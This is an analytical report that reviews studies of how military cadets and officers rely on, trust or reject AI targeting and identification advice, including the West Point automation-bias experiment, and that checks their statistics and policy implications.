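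In one story, people gain wisdom by using the technology for 20 or 30 years. They find that the early fears were exaggerated, and they understand the technology better than the people who panicked. In the other, the early fears were correct, but people have been corrupted and, having never lived without the technology, no longer notice what they have lost. Sparrow called it an open question whether the second story is true of AI, and insisted only that being used to something doesn't mean understanding it.

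Both accounts can be true, as the example of satellite navigation shows. A lieutenant who has used GPS all her life has good reason to trust it in peacetime, because it is accurate almost everywhere. That trust becomes dangerous if an enemy sends false signals that shift her GPS position by two kilometers. A major who learned to navigate with a map may notice before she does that the hill is on the wrong side of the road.

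Experience can also reduce trust. Lushenko cites a review by Glikson and Woolley (2020), which found that users' trust in AI often starts high and falls as they see it make mistakes. This finding weakens the corruption explanation only where users can see the mistakes. A driver learns within minutes that a navigation app has chosen a closed road, but an analyst who passes on a wrongly identified target may never find out, so her trust could stay just as high after years of use.

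In the same podcast, Henschke described a kind of trust that these surveys may miss. He said some philosophers treat trust as an unquestioning attitude, and he thought armies should encourage people to question AI. A cadet could rate a system's reliability 3 out of 5 in a survey, then follow its directions all day because it doesn't occur to him to check them. On the rating scale, he would look more cautious than a colonel who rates it 4 but checks every output.

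Sparrow's objection also applies to deferring to older officers. A colonel's doubts may come from having seen machines fail, or from habits formed with equipment the Army has since replaced. To find out whose trust is better founded, researchers have to give participants advice that is sometimes wrong and see who follows the bad advice and who ignores the good.

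## A target-identification test at West Point: how cadets use a machine's advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran a target-identification test at West Point in May 2025. They showed 236 cadets pictures of aircraft and asked whether each one was friendly or hostile. They then gave the cadets advice that was wrong about half the time and let them change their answers. They measured reliance on the advice by whether the cadets changed their answers.

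In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification of aircraft contributed to three deaths. They partly blame an organization that left the system on its automatic settings by default. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct identification.

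Keeping a person in the loop doesn't prevent errors like the Patriot's if that person approves whatever the machine recommends. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

### One aircraft, two answers

Each cadet first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The cadet then did five practice rounds, with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback, followed by ten real rounds. In the first five of these, part of the aircraft was obscured and the cadet had 10 seconds. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden and the cadet had 7 seconds.

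Suppose a cadet in the third round decides that the aircraft is an enemy. She then reads that an AI algorithm has identified it as friendly, and that the algorithm "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions." She sees her first answer again and gives a final one, either keeping "enemy" or switching to "friendly."

The computer varied three things about the advice at random. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, it had either finished extensive testing and training or was still going through them, and its recommendation was either right or wrong. This made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, the cadet learned that her team couldn't be reached, and her first answer was final.

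The "extensively tested" adviser was therefore no more accurate than the untested one. Both were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two possible answers. The cadets could not have known this beforehand, and in a real unit it would be sensible to prefer the adviser with more testing. But in this test, a cadet who could identify most of the aircraft herself would have scored best by ignoring all the advice.

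The design can detect only errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice. Operators also make errors of omission, such as missing an enemy aircraft because the software never flagged it. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that they couldn't test for these, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

### The public survey used for comparison

The comparison group comes from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran with the same task in 2022. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers. For the West Point study, the researchers kept only respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university, which left 702 people.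 Their average age was 22, and the cadets' was just under 23.

Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know how people's background in AI affects their use of its advice. They combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and predicted that reliance would rise and then fall as the index increased. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The results fit the prediction. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

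They call this an automation bias curve, but it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so it measures reliance. Its right-hand end is based on few people, since the index ran up to about 0.9 and three quarters of the respondents scored below roughly 0.31.

Skill at the task mattered too. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong later changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. This is a good sign, since people who can't tell the aircraft apart have more reason to listen.

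### How often cadets followed wrong advice

The West Point researchers counted errors only in rounds that had an AI adviser and were easy enough for a careful participant to work out the right answer from the picture. They counted switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias, and not switching to a correct one as algorithm aversion.

| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Young public |
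|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The adjusted figures come from a regression, a statistical method for estimating the gap between the groups after allowing for age, sex, practice score, AI background and beliefs about AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

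The adjusted figures are twice as high as the others almost entirely because they are based on different trials. The percentages in the first row divide the errors by all the trials, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The regression includes only trials in which the AI was wrong. If the AI was wrong in half the trials, the error rates become 7.8% (20 of 258) and 18.0% (143 of 796), almost the same as the regression's estimates. The figure of about 8% is therefore a better measure than 3.9% of how often cadets followed wrong advice.

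Twenty errors is a small number, and they came from at most 20 of the 236 cadets. The researchers report p < .001 for the simple comparison of 3.9% with 9.0%, but that test treats every trial as independent, although each person contributed several. The regression accounts for this, and in it the gap is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The direction of the difference is reasonably secure, but its size is much less certain.

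### What counts as algorithm aversion

The second row of the table appears to show that cadets turned down good advice 44% of the time, as often as the public did. The researchers conclude from this that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to take good advice. Neither conclusion is reliable, because of what the denominator seems to include.

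The paper describes its analysis as using trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the table seems to cover all the easier trials with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included an AI adviser, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted the first answer in about half of these, or 262, however skilled the cadets were. The reported total is 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560 trials with AI advice and 780 contradictions, and the reported total is 1,592.

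The 20 errors in the table appear to come from the easier rounds alone. The regression covers only those rounds, and its estimate of 8.3% implies about 21 errors in 258 trials, close to the table's count. A total of 516 would also fit contradictions from all ten rounds, but including the harder rounds should have produced more errors.

If the table does cover all these trials, "aversion" includes cases in which the cadet didn't reject the AI's advice. Suppose a cadet correctly answers "enemy," the AI's recommendation is also "enemy," and she keeps her answer. The coding would count her as averse to algorithms because she didn't switch to the correct answer, even though she had already given it.

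This seems to have happened often. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice, and the researchers coded 229 of those as aversion. All 229 could be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 89% of the 258 trials, but cadets had been right 77% of the time.

The table below shows this report's own calculations, not results the researchers reported. They assume that half the advice was correct, that people's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), and that people kept a correct answer when the AI agreed with it.

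| Step | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice (reported) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with correct advice (half) | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already correct | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong, so the AI disagreed | 59 | 382 |
| Trials coded as aversion (reported) | 229 | 718 |
| Aversion after removing answers that were already correct | 30 | 304 |
| Share of wrong first answers that people kept | 51% | 80% |

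On these assumptions, when the AI correctly contradicted a wrong answer, cadets kept that answer about half the time and the public about four times in five. The cadets would then have been better than the public at both taking good advice and resisting bad advice, and the paper's finding of equal aversion would be an artifact of the coding.

The estimate for cadets is too uncertain to replace the published one, though. If 240 trials had correct advice instead of 258, which could happen by chance, the cadets' figure would rise from 51% to 80%, the same as the public's. The cadets' first answers were also probably less accurate than during practice, when they had clear pictures and no time limit. If they were 65% accurate, the figure would be 68%. The arithmetic does show that 44.4% is not the rate at which cadets rejected good advice, and that most of the large difference between aversion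 and automation bias probably comes from people keeping answers that were already right.

A similar problem affects wrong advice, but accounting for it there widens the gap between the groups. A person can abandon a right answer only if they first had one. Under the same assumptions, cadets had about 199 such chances and made 20 errors (10%), while the public had about 414 and made 143 (35%). When a participant and the AI make the same mistake, the case counts as correctly rejecting bad advice.

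The West Point researchers warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. In the appendix to the earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn used a stricter definition, under which a person used advice well if their first answer was wrong, the advice was right and they switched. The West Point researchers recorded every first answer, so they could settle the matter by counting how often cadets kept a wrong answer when the advice was right.

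### A tested adviser or a human one

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when testing was still under way (p < .001). The rates were similar for AI advisers (6.5%) and human advisers (6.1%).

| Share of trials in which people switched | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
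| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Young members of the public barely distinguished between the advisers. In the full nine-country sample, which was large enough to reveal smaller differences, Horowitz and Kahn found that people also switched their answers more for well-tested advisers. People preferred the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Perhaps they expect even an unfinished AI to do better than a human trainee.

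The switching rates in the table above don't match the paper's summary statistics, in which cadets switched in 14% of the trials with advice and the public in 23%. Both figures are about twice those in the table. The lower rates may include only some of the switches, but the researchers don't explain the difference. The ratio between cadets and the public is similar in both sets, so the comparison between the groups still holds, but how often each group switched is uncertain.

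The researchers interpret the cadets' pattern as "justified confidence," the academy's term for trust that matches a system's real accuracy. It is reasonable for an officer to ask how well others have tested a program before relying on it, and the cadets did respond to that kind of evidence. But they had only a sentence claiming that the adviser was well tested, and in this experiment that claim was unrelated to accuracy, so cadets who followed the adviser described as well tested more often also followed its mistakes more often. A harder test would show cadets an adviser's record, say 19 right out of its last 20, and measure whether they rely on it more than on one that was right 12 times out of 20.

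The label "automation bias" may not fit, because cadets switched at similar rates for AI and human advisers. The main error count covers only AI advice. If cadets would have followed a human analyst's wrong advice just as often, their errors came from taking advice in general, not from the adviser being a machine. The switching rates suggest this, although they combine good and bad advice.

### Excited by AI, but doubtful of its accuracy

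After the ten rounds, participants said how far they agreed with seven statements about AI. The researchers report net agreement, which is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Cadets, net agreement | Young public, net agreement |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
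| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

Both groups were also interested in using AI in daily life, with net agreement of just over 50.

Defense One reported these numbers as ordinary percentages, for example that 79.5% of cadets described AI as exciting. The true share must be higher, because some cadets disagreed and the net figure subtracts them. The article also says that about twice as many cadets as members of the public worried about dangerous consequences. That doesn't follow from a net figure that is twice as high. If 60% of cadets agreed and 24% disagreed, their net agreement would be 36. If 50% of the public agreed and 34% disagreed, theirs would be 16. In that case only a fifth more cadets than civilians were worried. (The article also calls the adviser a chatbot, but nobody in the experiment chatted with it.)

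Cadets were much more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but less inclined than the public to think it is more accurate than people. This resembles the trust paradox, because believing AI is accurate is close to trusting its performance, and excitement is closer to support. The two aren't the same, though, because a cadet can find AI exciting without wanting the Army to adopt a particular weapon, and a program that is less accurate than a person can still be useful because it is faster.

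The researchers combined the seven answers into a trust index from 0 to 1, on which cadets averaged .61 and the public .59. The averages are almost equal even though the two groups disagree about whether AI is more accurate than people, so a single trust score hides differences in their answers. Soldiers' answers to the Army's questionnaire on armed robots also formed several groups.

In the regression, neither beliefs about AI nor AI background helped to predict who would follow wrong advice. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the regression had only 870 trials, most of them from civilians, and could have missed a modest link. Participants also answered the attitude questions after the task, so a person who had just seen the AI make an obvious mistake might have rated it lower.

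The larger public survey is also inconclusive. Horowitz and Kahn report that people who trusted AI more were more likely to switch, and that a description of thorough testing influenced mainly people whose trust was already above the median. But in their regressions, the coefficient on a measure they call AI sentiment is negative. Unless higher scores on that measure mean more negative views, people who felt better about AI were slightly less likely to take its advice, with other factors held constant. For now, a cadet's high trust rating is a poor basis for predicting how he will respond to the next recommendation.

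### Other reasons the cadets may have done better

The gap between cadets and civilians could have many causes, the most obvious being skill. The civilians identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, about what they would have scored by guessing. Their individual scores also varied only slightly more than if everyone had guessed (a standard deviation of 25 points, against 22). Most of the civilians probably either hadn't learned to tell the aircraft apart or weren't trying.

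This affects how to interpret their errors. A cadet who can see that the tail belongs to an enemy aircraft but switches her answer to "friendly" has ignored evidence. A cadet who only guessed "enemy" and switched because a well-tested program classified the aircraft as friendly has acted reasonably. The researchers would record automation bias in both cases, though only the first really fits the term.

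The gap hardly shrinks when the regression controls for practice scores, but a score from five pictures is a rough measure of skill. A person who identifies 77% of aircraft correctly in the long run would get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time. Controlling for practice scores therefore removes only part of the effect of skill, and the estimated effect of being at West Point may include the rest.

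The practice score also showed no detectable link with following wrong advice, but this does not rule out skill as an explanation. Skilled people are less inclined to give up a right answer, but they have more right answers to give up, and the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, a researcher would have to look only at trials in which the first answer was right and the AI disagreed.

The surveys are also almost three years apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT after the public answered in 2022, so the cadets had much more opportunity to see AI make confident mistakes. The researchers argue that this matters little, because aircraft recognition doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. But they also say that some of the cadets' greater AI background undoubtedly comes from wider use of AI since 2022. If exposure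 changed the cadets, it presumably changed civilians of the same age too, so a public sample from 2025 might have done better or worse than the 2022 one.

The cadets had considerably more of that background than the public. They averaged .41 on the index, compared with .25, and 59% had studied science or engineering, compared with 36%. Thirty-three cadets (14%) answered both knowledge questions correctly, as did only 25 of the 9,000 adults in the earlier survey. The researchers suggest that cadets are past the point on the curve where a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. However, they changed the index for this study, giving factual knowledge more weight and counting a technical degree as experience, so its values can't be compared directly with the earlier curve. If background explained the gap between the two groups, controlling for it should also have narrowed the gap,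 but it didn't. The regression allowed only for a straight-line effect of background, though, so it could have missed an effect that rises and then falls.

The groups also differ in nationality. The comparison group came from nine countries, and the reported regression does not control for country, although Horowitz and Kahn did so in their earlier analysis. If the group's 702 members were spread evenly across the countries, only about 78 were American. Restricting the comparison to Americans would remove this problem but leave a very small sample.

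The cadets also had more reason to study details such as the wing tips. They were earning a little course credit, and telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones is relevant to their future jobs. The comparison group, which included people in Sweden and Japan, was answering a pollster's questionnaire. Its members had only to have attended some university, while West Point selects its students competitively.

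A fairer comparison would use American students at similarly selective universities, tested in the same month with the same incentive. It would show whether cadets differ from these students, but not whether the cadets' AI training explains any difference.

### A test with Israeli personnel

Kahn and her co-authors describe their results as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), followed within weeks, appearing online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of a decision aid that the military uses in targeting.

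According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, not the automation bias that many people fear. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. It weakened when the interface included "explainable AI" features, which also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

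Both studies suggest that people with military training don't simply accept a machine's advice. The Israeli study also measured the effect of the stakes, which the West Point test couldn't do. Cadets who misidentified an aircraft faced no penalty, and their mistakes caused no deaths even in the fictional scenario. If possible civilian deaths make people more reluctant to act on an algorithm's advice, cadets in a realistic strike scenario might follow wrong advice even less often, but they might also reject more good advice.

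The two studies may mean different things by aversion, however. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, participants in the Israeli experiments preferred recommendations from human analysts to those from an AI. At West Point, aversion meant not switching to a correct answer, and cadets treated human and AI advice almost alike. A strike decision also has no answer that participants can check against a picture, so it's harder to say when rejecting the advice was a mistake.

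Another commenter quotes a passage from the Israeli paper about Lavender, an AI system that reportedly identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. Many operators reportedly came to trust it so much that they approved a target in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wonders whether participants in the experiments behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. They may have, but workload could also explain the difference between them and the Lavender operators. An operator who has approved hundreds of recommendations and is under pressure to approve more may stop looking for mistakes. The West Point cadets judged ten aircraft each, too few to show whether their caution would last through a shift.

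## What the surveys imply for training and policy

At the end of his 2023 article on the four types of warfare, Lushenko advised US military leaders to teach officers the merits and limits of AI, test new systems more, clarify the rules for using them, and temper their expectations of how far AI will change war. Much of this advice would be sensible even without survey evidence. Pfaff and colleagues had already called for wide AI literacy in February 2023, eight months before the war-college surveys. Surveys could help show which measures would work, but none of these surveys tested a course or a policy change.

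### Did training make the West Point cadets better?

The best evidence for training comes from the West Point test, in which cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians did. Kahn and colleagues write that the cadets' training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, though they "cannot definitively prove" it. They suggest more firmly in their conclusion that education and training can reduce some of the biases. Defense One left the caution out of its headline, writing that West Pointers "can be trained" to evaluate AI better. It reported that West Point made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25, and that this and other efforts "seemed to work." Horowitz told the outlet only that training against automation bias "could be effective."

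The researchers did not test cadets before and after their AI instruction, and they had no untrained cadets for comparison because West Point teaches every cadet something about AI. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the cadets' advantage may have come from their skill at recognizing aircraft. If so, an hour of practice at recognizing aircraft would help a cadet more than an hour of instruction in AI.

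A short course might even do harm. In their nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on its advice the most. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn, a two-day introduction could make an officer overconfident.

Many governments have endorsed training without waiting for proof that it works. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve these systems, partly to reduce automation bias.

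### An experiment on AI instruction

To find out whether instruction works, a researcher could randomly assign cadets to three groups. One would take a course on how AI systems fail, another would spend the same number of hours practicing aircraft recognition, and the third would wait and take the AI course a term later. All three groups would then take the target-identification test, and take it again after six months. If the recognition group improved as much as the AI group, the Army would learn that it should teach aircraft recognition rather than how AI systems fail.

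The test would have to be longer than the one in May 2025. Each cadet then saw, on average, only about one of the easier aircraft with wrong AI advice. Suppose a course cut the rate of following such advice from 8% to 4%. With the old test, a study would need about 500 cadets in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If each cadet instead judged 100 aircraft with an AI that was right 80% of the time, each would receive 20 wrong recommendations, and about 80 cadets per group could be enough. (This assumes a weak correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers.)

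A mostly accurate AI would also make the test harder in a useful way. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The adviser at West Point was wrong half the time, so cadets who were good at the task could see it making mistakes, which may have kept them alert. They might check much less after watching a program get 30 aircraft right in a row.

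The researcher should also count how often cadets reject good advice, because a course that taught them to ignore the machine would reduce automation bias to zero. An Australian experiment suggests that this danger is real. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared near the soldiers, and clicked a mouse to shoot. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so they should shoot someone aiming a rifle but not someone holding a camera.

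Some clips carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. The trainees did need help, because some of them shot a person who posed no threat. In one series of clips, they decided correctly less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle.

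The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect. In one of the four statistical models, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with some harm as well as a large benefit. Dobos and colleagues also told the trainees beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which they think may have led some to ignore the labels. If so, a course that focuses on AI's failures could have the same effect.

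### Learning to plan without the machine

In the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Lushenko described dividing an Army War College class into three groups for a planning exercise. One group worked without AI, another used it to check for anything they had missed, and the third used it from the start to write a policy. After comparing notes, the class decided that experience and expertise let officers recognize when the AI's output was nonsense. Lushenko concluded that officers at every rank from lieutenant to colonel should first learn to plan without AI and add it afterwards.

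This is a reasonable teaching method, but student feedback is weak evidence that it produces better plans. Lushenko did not say whether he assigned the groups at random or whether anyone graded their work. Random assignment would be easy to add, as would grading by people who did not know which group wrote each plan.

In the same podcast, Sparrow argued for teaching the manual skills on practical grounds, because telling people to check a machine's information before they fire is useless if they can no longer check it. He pointed to airlines, which train people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and require them to keep up the skills they need when that happens. An army has a further reason to do the same, since it may lose the software altogether. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take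 place where connections are poor or nonexistent.

### Whose preferences should the Army build for?

Lushenko's Modern War Institute article recommends that the military align its concepts, doctrine and policies for AI with what servicemembers expect, because this "promises to encourage more trust." But servicemembers do not all expect the same things. In November 2023, Lushenko repeated his conjoint experiment with nearly 500 ROTC cadets across the country, who gave more than 4,000 ratings. The cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers had a month earlier and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed the most to the mission.

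The article doesn't give the size of these differences, but their direction is a problem for the recommendation. Less accurate systems misidentify more targets, so if the Army built what these cadets would accept, their future commanders could distrust the weapons for good reason.

Preferences are also weak evidence about what works. War-college officers trusted systems more when a person could take control, so they would probably resist systems that allow this less. Their trust doesn't show that the person would prevent mistakes.

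More testing is easier to defend, because it can reveal faults regardless of what officers think of it. Advertising the testing is riskier. Cadets at West Point relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested than on another adviser, even though the first was no more accurate. A unit that receives a program with a reassuring label could make the same mistake, so the Army should publish the program's error rates and the conditions in which it measured them.

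The advice to explain how US policy relates to international law goes beyond the data. In the conjoint experiment, officers trusted regulated technologies more than unregulated ones, but none of them read an explanation of the law. An accurate explanation might lower their trust. For example, an officer who assumes that a person must approve every strike would learn that Directive 3000.09 does not require this. Officers should still know this, since they may be held responsible for a strike. A researcher could measure the effect by giving half the officers a one-page summary of the rules, then having all of them rate the same systems.

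### Trust that a system deserves

Raising trust is a poor aim by itself, because its effect depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose an officer identifies 80% of vehicles correctly without help. If her new software identifies 70% correctly and the Army persuades her to defer to it, she will get ten more vehicles wrong in every hundred. If the software is right 95% of the time, deferring to it will mean fifteen fewer errors. A survey that measures only her trust in the software can't show whether raising that trust would reduce her errors or add to them.

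In the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Henschke distinguished between trusting a system and the system being worthy of trust. This distinction matters for policy and for interpreting one of Lushenko's results. Officers with more education trusted AI less, so the education Lushenko recommends might reduce trust in the systems he wants officers to work with. That would be a success if officers had been trusting those systems more than they deserved. Henschke compared teaching soldiers when to trust AI to teaching them the laws of war, which many people may once have thought soldiers could not learn. Soldiers now learn when to question an order and when to follow it, and he thinks they could learn the same about an AI's output.

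When someone can check a system's answers, its track record can show how much trust it deserves. Pfaff calls problems with checkable answers, such as classifying enemy vehicles, puzzles, a term he takes from John Kay and Mervyn King. Predicting an enemy commander's intent is a mystery, because no amount of data yields an answer that the staff can verify beforehand. Even the outcome may not show whether the system deserved trust, since the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data can succeed.

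For mysteries, Pfaff wants commanders to judge the whole team of people and machines by its fit with the situation. They would ask whether the system presents the relevant information clearly, and whether the team draws plausible explanations from it and revises them when events contradict them. If a program predicts an attack on a bridge but enemy engineers start clearing a road ten miles away, a team with good fit notices and reconsiders the prediction.

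Pfaff's argument is theoretical, and he reports no trial in which commanders who assessed fit made better decisions than those who assessed reliability. Commanders could also misjudge the fit of a staff they had trained themselves. A wargame could test the idea, because the umpires know the enemy's plan and can time how long each staff takes to abandon a wrong prediction.

Pfaff also repeats a warning from the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Whether this is true depends on how fast attention falls. Suppose software makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations and an officer catches eight, so two get through. If an improved version makes five errors but the officer, now less attentive, catches only two, three get through, more than before. But software that makes only one error in 100 is safer than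 either version even when nobody checks it. The warning therefore applies most to systems that are good enough to make people relax but still make many mistakes, and an army could easily buy such a system.

Explanations on the screen might help officers decide which recommendations deserve trust. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the experiment on Israeli personnel published as *Black Box Warfare*. Giving participants more detailed information made them as willing to approve strikes that relied on software as strikes that relied on human intelligence officers. But an explanation is useful only if it raises acceptance of good recommendations more than of bad ones. Kahn and colleagues note research suggesting that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know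 little about AI.

### How fast will officers let war change?

Lushenko thought AI might bring evolution in war rather than revolution. The officers he surveyed trusted and supported AI far less than the enthusiasm around its military use would suggest, so he advised leaders to prepare for disappointment. But officers' attitudes are a poor guide to how fast the military will adopt AI, because most officers don't decide what the Pentagon buys. He also found that officers can support a system they distrust, which suggests that distrust need not slow adoption much.

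The 2026 war against Iran is evidence against the claim that adoption will be slow. Kahn and colleagues describe AI decision aids as a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. They rely on press reporting, and an outsider can't tell how much of the speed came from the software. Still, less than three years after Lushenko's survey, US commanders were reportedly using such aids extensively in a major war. Lushenko could reply that he was also writing about what wins wars, which he thinks is still a country's willingness to sacrifice lives and money for its aims. The faster strikes don't refute that view, but his survey measured officers' trust in AI, which isn't evidence for it.

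Orders can also lead officers to act differently than they would prefer. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organization causes the resulting errors, not operator bias. Their example is Lavender, the Israeli system whose operators reportedly approved targets within seconds. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the early reports were probably wrong about this, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If that is correct, a survey of the operators' trust would have missed the most important decision. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such procedures in experiments on teams.

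Time pressure has a similar effect. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional targeting process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. A reviewer has more than three days for each target in the traditional process, but one working alone for ten hours has only 12 minutes for each of the AI system's targets. An officer could sincerely say in a survey that she wants a person to approve every strike, yet that person could have little chance to say no. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgment may become merely procedural at such speeds.

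Shereshevsky is more worried that armies with software that finds many more targets could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. Better checking would not solve this problem. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but don't require them to, and armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike everything. He says the argument is theoretical and that nobody knows whether armies would destroy less without the software. The surveys of US officers don't address his concern, because they measured how far officers trust or support a system, not how many lawful strikes they would order with it. A scenario experiment could give some officers a list of five lawful targets and others a list of 50, and compare how many strikes they approve.

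### Answers from before the war

The average levels of trust are probably the most out of date of the results from before the war against Iran. In 2023 many officers had to imagine the machine they were rating, while some of their successors will have used Maven in combat. That experience could have raised their trust if the targets turned out to be real, or lowered it if they saw mistakes that the press never reported.

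Officers' ranking of the features is more likely to have lasted than their general level of trust in AI. An officer who has worked with Maven for months may trust AI more and still prefer a system that kills fewer civilians and that a person can stop. This is a guess, and the preference for human control could weaken among officers who have seen approvals delay urgent strikes. The war with Iran also differed from the one in the conjoint experiment, which described a peer adversary. Officers who learned to trust a targeting aid against Iran might trust it too much against China, whose forces could do more to jam or deceive it.

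Lushenko could find out by giving the same profiles to a new class at the same two colleges. Assuming officers' average ratings again varied by about .15 on the 0-to-1 scale, 100 officers from each year would give a margin of error of about .04 on the change, or a sixth of a point on the five-point scale. The new class would include some officers who had used AI in the war and some who had not. Any difference between the two groups' ratings could reflect their jobs as well as their experience, so he would need to ask what each officer used the system for and whether they ever learned that it had been wrong.
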